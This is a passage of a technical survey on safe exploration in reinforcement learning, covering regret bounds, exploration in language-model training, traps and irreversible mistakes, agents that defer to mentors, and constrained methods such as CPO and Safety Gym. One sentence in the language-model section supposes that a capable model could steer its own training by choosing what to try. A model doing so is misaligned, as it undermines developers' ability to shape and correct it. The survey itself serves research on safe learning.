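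These methods need a table of states. In a video game or on a computer desktop, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so programmers often add a bonus for novelty to the reward. With a table, the bonus might be 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Without a table, they can train a second network to predict what the agent will see next and use its error as the bonus, a method usually called curiosity. A well-known weakness is that random static on a television is never predictable, so the agent may keep watching it. The agent also gets the bonus for any new outcome, good or bad, so it would receive the full bonus the first time it broke a machine.

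### What exploration costs

Regret measures the price of learning. Jaksch and colleagues leave out discounting and write ρ* for the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run. After T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the regret is

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero. The result for UCRL2 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

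Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Their lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. For S and A of at least 10, and D and T large enough, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Number of states | 10 |
| A | Number of actions in each state | 10 |
| D | Diameter | 20 steps |
| T | Steps taken so far | 1 trillion |
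| δ | Chance that the upper bound fails | 0.05 |

The diameter, D, is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In the chain of ten states, it is 9. The diameter matters because an agent that tries a bad action may need up to D steps, on average, to get back to where it was earning high rewards. In the workshop, the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot get from Broken to Working, so the bound does not apply.

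With the example values, UCRL2 loses at most about 119 billion in total reward, or 0.12 per step, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on regret is about 670,000. Both bounds grow at the same rate with T and A, apart from a logarithm, but the upper bound depends more strongly on D and S and has a much larger constant. The upper bound is also uninformative for roughly the first 12 billion steps, because until then it exceeds T, and no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing what makes an environment hard to learn than for predicting how a particular agent will perform.

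The square root of T comes from the difficulty of telling similar actions apart. If two actions differ in average reward by a gap g, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/g² trials. Each trial of the worse action loses g on average, so the total loss is about 1/g. This loss grows as the gap shrinks, until the gap is too small to detect in T steps. That happens near g = 1/√T, where the loss is about √T. If the best policy beats all others by a fixed margin, the agent eventually identifies it, and Jaksch and colleagues show that the expected regret then grows only with the logarithm of T.

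Q-learning can also be optimistic, by adding a bonus to the estimates for actions the agent has seldom tried. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for tasks that return the agent to the start after every H steps. Regret here is the difference in value between the best policy and the policy the agent was using, summed over T episodes. Ignoring logarithms, it is at most of the order √(H³SAT) + H⁴SA, which matches the lower bound for large T. The diameter doesn't appear in the formula because the reset limits the reward lost through any mistake to the rest of one episode.

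All these guarantees assume that the agent has a complete list of the states. Zhu and colleagues drop that assumption. When their agent lands in a state it did not know existed, it takes the action that looks best on average across the states it does know, and assigns the new state the average of their values. The regret still grows only with √T, but the proof requires a condition that nobody can check before exploring. This "homeland condition", as they call it, is that with high probability no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one.

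Regret measures only lost reward. Two learners can have the same regret after breaking very different numbers of machines, if the reward function gives only a small penalty for breaking one.

### Planning over beliefs

Bellman's idea of counting the controller's knowledge as part of the state gives, in principle, an exact answer to how much to explore. Researchers call the resulting model a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and the belief b assigns a probability to each MDP the agent might be in. After every step the agent updates b by Bayes' rule. The Bellman equation becomes

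V(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a, b) × [ r + γV(s′, b′) ],

where P is now an average over the MDPs, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the belief after seeing s′ and r. The agent knows its own beliefs and how it will revise them, so this is ordinary planning with a known model, and the value of information is already in V(s′, b′).

For example, suppose the workshop's machine has a new setting that cannot damage it. The setting gives a reward of either 2 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 30% chance to 2. The expected reward is 0.6, so a greedy agent stays with careful use, which gives 1. But one trial would reveal which reward the setting gives. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the setting and keeping it only if it works has an expected return of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 9 = 12.3, compared with 10 for never trying it. The agent should try the setting if the chance that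 it works is above 1 in 11.

Fast use is a different case. Suppose the agent believes that p, the chance of breaking the machine, is either 0.02 or 0.5. Using the machine fast forever is worth 16.95 in the first case and 3.64 in the second. The agent learns nothing about p from careful use, and it gets evidence that p is high from fast use only when the machine breaks, which is too late to help. So the agent should either use the machine fast until it breaks or never use it fast. It should choose fast use if it assigns p = 0.02 a probability above about 48%.

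An agent that starts at 40% will therefore always use the machine carefully, even if p is really 0.02, and will never learn that fast runs rarely break it. An agent that starts at 50% will run it fast, and if p is really 0.5, it will break the machine after two runs on average. Both agents plan perfectly given their beliefs. Whether the machine breaks depends on the initial belief, called the prior, and the theory doesn't include a way to find a good one.

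The computation is also infeasible in all but small problems. With ten states and two actions, each step has 20 combinations of action and next state, so looking just ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹³ possible futures, each with its own belief. Optimistic bonuses and posterior sampling are substitutes that need less computation, because they make the agent explore without calculating the value of each piece of information.

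### Exploration in language models

A pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with something like a prior, because it has learned from a great deal of human text which continuations are likely. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would effectively never write a correct proof. Because the pretrained model has this prior, developers can let it write several answers and reinforce the ones that succeed.

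For mathematics and programming, a program often checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples perhaps eight answers to one problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as that answer's weight in a policy gradient update. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If none is correct, all the weights are 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

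A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the starting model cannot produce any correct answer. In practice, a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so the developers' budget for samples limits exploration. Because training can reinforce only what the model tries, a capable model could influence its own training by choosing what to try.

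Training also tends to make the model's answers more alike. Suppose the model knows two correct ways to solve a problem and uses one ten times as often as the other. Training will sample and reinforce the common one ten times as often, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the rare one's probability may fall toward zero. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small language model Qwen3-4B-Base before and after GRPO on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model's answers nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem".

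The average score can improve despite this loss. Researchers measure the loss with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Then pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

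### New strategies or old ones made more likely

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new strategies or only makes it use existing ones more often. The answer matters for safety because, if training can only make existing strategies more frequent, people could learn in advance what a trained model might do by sampling the base model enough times.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva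 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. When they raised the randomness of the trained model's outputs to match the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k. They also claim that the trained model's reasoning was already among the base model's likely outputs, but this rests partly on a test with only two problems. They found that distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's worked answers, did extend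 what a model could solve.

In the same year, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their ProRL project, after much longer training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling.

In a more recent reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question whether a fall in pass@256 is good evidence that nothing new has appeared. If a model gets one answer in eight right, they point out, its chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts is already almost 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers and make it lose the ability to solve other problems. In their runs with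 a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised the average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pushing it away from those answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their related method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems out of 30, and pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on their other three benchmarks. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it once in 500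 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on a small task, so they controlled everything it had seen. The model first learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter within 256 tokens, rewarding only the final result. For the harder strings, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The two hardest levels had 32 problems in total, and the base model found no solution in 1,024 attempts at each problem, which suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 10,000.

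After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge rules. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" into "a" in a single step. These merged steps became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. A comparison model trained to copy its own successful answers found fewer merged steps and picked up many invalid shortcuts, because it also copied the errors in those answers. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

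So training can produce a working strategy that nobody would find by sampling the base model a thousand times, even though the model already had every component of it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training improves sub-tasks the model can already solve and builds longer chains of reasoning from them. Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a task has five steps that each succeed 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 1% of the time; if training raises each step to 90%, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. The grammar experiment is small and artificial, but it shows that what a base model produces in a few hundred samples does not limit what it can learn through training.

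Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) studied where in an answer the improvement comes from. GRPO had raised the model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

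The trained model contributed a small number of tokens that the base model would seldom produce. The base model wrote 96% of the text, but this is weaker support for amplification than it looks, because an early token changes everything after it, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%, and a method that exaggerates the base model's existing tendencies gave no consistent gain on these problems. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts compared with 61.4%, although it has to run both models at every step.

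### Exploring a new environment after training

A language-model agent may also need to explore while doing its job, for example in a software system it has never used. Rewarding an agent for completing tasks does not reliably teach it to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three text-based environments with no task and up to 100 steps to look around. They listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover, and measured what share each agent found. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar states.

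Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary training with training that rewarded agents for the share of the list they covered. This made the agents explore more widely, and they did better on later tasks when they could look around first and write themselves a summary. One of the environments was ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent can open every cupboard and pick up every object without doing any harm.

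## Mistakes that cannot be undone

In ALFWorld, an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can close it again. Most guarantees for learning agents assume that every mistake can be undone like this. The regret bound for UCRL2 needs a finite diameter, so it assumes a *communicating* MDP, where for any two states some policy eventually leads from one to the other. The bound for optimistic Q-learning relies instead on resets, which also let the agent recover from mistakes.

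Papers on exploration often use *ergodicity* to mean the ability to get from any state to any other, although the word has stricter meanings in other fields. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. Assuming that the system can be reset is just as strong outside a simulator, because somebody has to carry out the reset, which in the workshop means buying a new machine.

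A state that the agent can't leave is harmful only if the rewards there are poor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Without discounting, Broken is a trap, because the workshop forever loses at least the 1 per step that careful use would have earned. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss from the same breakdown is at most about 10.5. The choice of discount factor therefore affects whether the same permanent breakdown counts as an unlimited loss or a moderate one.

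### A machine that breaks before the agent can learn

Suppose the workshop knows that p is either 0.10 or 0.12, but not which. A conventional statistical test, with a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about 1,850 fast uses. A machine lasts about ten fast uses, so the test would break about 185 machines.

One machine provides almost no evidence about whether p is 0.10 or 0.12. A breakdown on the tenth fast run is only 1.02 times as likely at p = 0.10 as at p = 0.12. Even fifty fast runs without a breakdown would be only about three times as likely at 0.10, but only about one in 200 machines with p = 0.10 lasts that long.

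In this case a wrong guess loses little reward, because fast and careful use have nearly the same value. The agent needs too many trials to detect a small risk. A larger difference in p would be easier to detect, but more dangerous to test for. If p might be 0.5, a few runs would be enough to find out, but if it is 0.5, the first run has an even chance of breaking the machine.

### Heaven or Hell

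The workshop's agent at least knows that careful use is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which the agent starts with two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot undo its choice.

The agent cannot find out which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell before it acts. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. If the agent chooses the first action with probability q, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − q in the environment where the first action leads to Heaven, and with probability q in the environment where the second does. One of these probabilities is at least a half. Over T steps, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least (T − 1)/2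 in one of the two environments, and its average loss per step there does not go to zero as T grows.

Neither a better exploration method nor more computing power helps, because the agent has no evidence about which action leads to Heaven. An optimistic agent assumes that both do, and a cautious one assumes that both lead to Hell, so neither has a reason to prefer one action. A planner that has the model can simply choose the action that leads to Heaven, so this danger comes entirely from not knowing the environment.

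If one action is known to be safe, the agent can avoid Hell by never trying anything else. But then it might miss Heaven, so it can't be guaranteed low regret compared with the best policy. A useful guarantee has to assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent knows enough in advance to avoid the bad action, or that it can ask somebody who knows. Otherwise, the guarantee has to set a lower standard for the agent.

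### Counting a ruined agent as a success

A weaker standard can fail badly. Some researchers measure regret by comparing the agent, at every step, with the best policy from its current state. By this measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly from its second step onwards, because all actions there give the same low reward. In the workshop, the best possible value after a breakdown is 0 and the agent gets 0, so its regret from then on is 0.

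The same thing can happen in work that divides learning into episodes without resetting the environment. Kosoy points out that such an analysis may compare the agent's performance in each episode with the best it could have done given what happened in earlier ones. If the agent ruins itself in the first of 1,000 episodes, this counts against it only in that episode. According to Kosoy, learners designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

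When regret measures only how well an agent makes the best of a bad situation, low regret is no evidence that the agent is safe, because the measure leaves out the damage the agent did on the way there. There are still reasons to want an agent that does this well, particularly if it did not cause the situation.

### Agents that must try everything

In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a goal of this kind for agents in very general environments. The environment may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, may change over time, and may never return to an earlier state. Its probabilities only have to be ones that a computer could calculate. Write h for the history so far, V^π(h) for the value of the agent's policy π from that point on, and V*(h) for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly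 asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as time goes on. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

V*(h) is the best value achievable from the agent's actual history h, including any accidents. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) therefore describes an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally". Asymptotic optimality is thus a much weaker requirement than low regret against the best policy from the beginning, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even this weaker requirement is dangerous.

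Their theorem concerns any event E, such as the destruction of the agent. E is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring for ever, and following a fixed policy from there for some number of steps would cause E with at least some fixed positive probability. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause E or reach a point after which E is no longer accessible. When E is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe these outcomes as being destroyed and being incapacitated.

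The main step of the proof is a lemma that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tries some sequence five times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. A second environment could be identical to the real one except that the sixth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two environments without making the sixth attempt, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for a value that stays below 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. But the definition requires it to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including this one. The agent must therefore make the sixth attempt, and by the same argument the seventh, and so on.

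If each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding E through n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, this is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. With unlimited attempts, the chance goes to zero. The proof does not depend on what E is, so the agent will also do any harmless thing that remains accessible. It destroys itself by accident because it hasn't ruled out destruction as a way to reach Heaven.

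A critic could question several of the assumptions, especially the demand that an agent perform well in every computable environment, including ones where jumping off a roof for the sixth time brings eternal bliss. A designer can drop that demand. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans perfectly over its beliefs about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how with a simplified agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again, even though the reward may still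 change to 1.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long this takes. The agent must try everything infinitely often, but the intervals between attempts may grow without limit, so it might survive for longer than anybody needs it. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program with no way to destroy itself can still play chess. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of ability if it could no longer bring about its own destruction, but a well-protected computer might be an exception. The No Heaven assumption matters less in practice, because the asymptotically optimal agents researchers have designed so far try everything infinitely often even without it.

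These objections limit what we can infer from the theorem about any actual system. But Cohen and colleagues are still right to conclude that asymptotic optimality is a poor goal for an agent in a dangerous environment, because an agent that is meant to survive has to leave some possibilities untested.

### Keeping a way back

Eight years earlier, Moldovan and Abbeel had proposed a criterion for what to leave untested. Their agent starts in a home state and has a belief about which MDP it is in. Somebody recalls it at a random time. A policy for exploring is *δ-safe* if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief and over where the agent might be. In the workshop, home is the Working state. At p = 0.10, requiring δ = 0.95 would rule out even one fast run.

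Some simpler definitions of safety don't work. Labelling states and actions as safe or unsafe fails because an action may be safe as part of one policy and fatal as part of another. Knowing that some way home exists isn't enough either. If the agent knows that going either up or left will get it back, but not which, it may choose the wrong one.

Averaging the possible environments into a single model and checking safety there also fails. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck behind the door forever.

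Safety under the correct definition is hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. They show that any 3SAT problem, a standard type of hard logic puzzle, can be turned into a map where each path is open or closed depending on whether a certain statement is true. There is a possible way home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast general test for safety would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

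Their algorithm tests a stricter condition instead. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain, and they prove that the resulting figure is never higher than the true chance of getting home. The agent first computes the best return policy, then looks for the most informative exploring policy that keeps this figure at δ or above. The stricter condition may rule out some safe policies.

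They tested the algorithm in a simulation of a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares of 20 metres. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It started with a map made from orbit and could measure heights more precisely as it got closer. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps, as a reduction in entropy:

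| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. With a safety requirement of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that had to be 98% safe according to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the one with no requirement. The safe rover took about 6 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

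The rover could learn while staying cautious because it could find out about dangerous ground without driving onto it. It could see ahead, it had the orbital map, and it knew exactly which slopes it could climb, so only the heights were uncertain. The workshop's agent, by contrast, can learn about p only from a fast run. The probabilities in the table are also only as accurate as the rover's beliefs, so with a wrong map it could calculate that it was 98% safe and still drive into a crater.

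### Asking somebody who knows

A mentor can supply information that the agent can't get safely on its own. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can solve the problem by asking one question of someone who knows the answer. But an agent that needs an answer at every step saves the mentor little work, so theorists study whether an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that in the limit the agent does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee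 collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

This makes only the exploration safe. Mentee may still enter a trap when it takes the action it believes is best, if it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

Kosoy's agent can delegate actions to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It chooses its policy by posterior sampling, but it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It removes hypotheses from the list when their probability falls too low.

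The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but it can otherwise perform poorly. If every action is safe, for example, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to it would do no better than chance.

Regret grows at most as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows at most as the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret becomes 1,000 times larger and the bound on delegations only ten times larger. The number of hypotheses, N, is more of a problem, because both bounds grow roughly as N to the power 1.5, and a realistic environment could require an enormous number of hypotheses. The true environment must also be among them. If it isn't, the agent may take an action that the real advisor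 never would, because under every remaining hypothesis the advisor sometimes takes it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models. Their agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks the mentor when every available policy has a worst-case result of zero. It also asks, with some randomness in the decision, when it estimates that the mentor might do sufficiently better.

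The safety result is that the agent probably respects precedent. Take an event E that has never happened, such as somebody using the machine fast. One of the agent's models matches the true environment except that all rewards are zero forever after E. Until E happens, this model's predictions are the same as the true environment's, so the evidence can't count against it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the model in its set, and causing E then has a worst case of zero. Its pessimism therefore leads it to do something else or ask the mentor. The proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything also depends on an imaginary environment, but one in which the untried action leads to Heaven instead of Hell.

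The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent assigned to the true environment at the start, and c is how probable the version with the disaster was in comparison. Suppose w is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100. For a 99% guarantee, β must then be at least 0.9999999. A period at the beginning in which the mentor takes all the actions can raise w and make this less extreme.

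The main attraction of the result is that the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it in advance. The mentor doesn't have to be able to describe it either, but must not cause it. If the mentor uses the machine fast even once, that event has a precedent and the guarantee for it lapses. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent is also impossible to compute except with very simple sets of models. The worst-case model makes the agent cautious in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't need a separate way to detect them. But if β is too low, or no model in the set can detect the event, the agent treats the unprecedented action like any other.

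Both approaches require the agent to reason about a list of possible environments that includes the true one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace this list with a measure of how similar two situations are. They assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. They aim to make the total chance of catastrophe go to zero, not just the average chance per step, because a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps.

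Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a mentor who could avoid it with certainty. The mentor's policy may be so irregular that the agent can learn too little from answers in some situations about what to do in others. They also show that an agent can learn the mentor's policy safely by asking for help, even when mistakes are permanent, if the policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes have no lasting effects.

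In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action by predicting what the mentor would do. The agent takes this action if the current situation is close enough to an earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. Otherwise, it asks for help and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving its predictions.

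Regret here is the difference between the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the reward the agent earned. An agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven adds to its regret with every step it spends there. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. The agent never uses the rewards to learn, and the mentor must know what to do in any situation the agent might get into.

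If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions over T steps grow at most as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), apart from constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss and the rate of asking both go to zero. But they may do so extremely slowly:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Growth of questions | Increase in T needed to cut the rate of asking tenfold |
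|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 times |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million times |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² times |

The agent must ask about something near every kind of situation it might meet, and each added dimension multiplies the number of small regions it has to cover. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that collecting a set of examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

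The algorithm also has to measure distances between situations perfectly. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask the mentor for help and may take an action that was right in a situation that only looked similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat the larger one as familiar and apply what the mentor had said about the smaller one. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when a machine-learning system is in a situation unlike those it has learned from.

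## Methods that keep exploration within limits

The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has to know what to do in every situation. Most methods that engineers use require less, and may need only a count of accidents or a rule about what must never happen. But no learner can avoid a trap it has no information about, so somebody always has to supply some knowledge in advance. The methods differ in what that knowledge is and in what happens if it is wrong.

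### A budget for accidents

The most common approach adds a second signal to the MDP, a *cost*, which the agent receives when something unsafe happens. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define the resulting constrained MDP as the problem of finding the policy π that will

maximise V^π(s) subject to C^π(s) ≤ d, for every state s.

V^π(s) is the value of state s under policy π, C^π(s) is the expected discounted cost starting from s, and d is the limit on that cost. Designers only have to decide how much cost they will tolerate, not how much reward an accident is worth.

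The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian combines the two signals into one quantity,

L(π, λ) = V^π − λ(C^π − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to increase L. After each batch of experience, the training program also changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

Here C is the cost measured in that batch and η is a step size. The penalty weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

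Suppose breaking the workshop's machine has a cost of 1, and p = 0.10. Always choosing fast use has an expected discounted cost of 0.526, and careful use has none. Fast use adds one unit of return for each unit of expected cost, so it is worthwhile whenever λ is below 1. With a limit of 0.1 on expected discounted cost, the best policy chooses fast use about 11% of the time and has a return of 10.1.

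This policy breaks the machine with a probability of 1.1% per step, so the machine lasts 91 steps on average and is certain to break eventually. The policy still meets the limit of 0.1 because discounting makes later breakdowns count for little. Averaging over episodes can also hide accidents. If 24 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 600, the average is 24, which meets a limit of 25.

The agent will also usually exceed the limit before it learns to meet it. If λ starts at 0, breaking a machine carries no penalty at first, and λ rises only after machines have broken. With a step size of 0.1, λ takes 24 updates to rise above 1, and each update needs a new batch of machines.

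In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every policy within the limit during training. Each update searches only policies close to the current one, because recent experience gives more accurate predictions for those. Of the policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If there are none, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. The predictions can be wrong, so the actual cost can still exceed the limit.

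Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals or push objects without touching hazards. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the methods they compared, including CPO and Lagrangian ones, easily solved the simplest tasks but could not handle the hardest. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The methods in the comparison could not do this, because they learned about hazards by hitting them.

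### Recent results with cost limits

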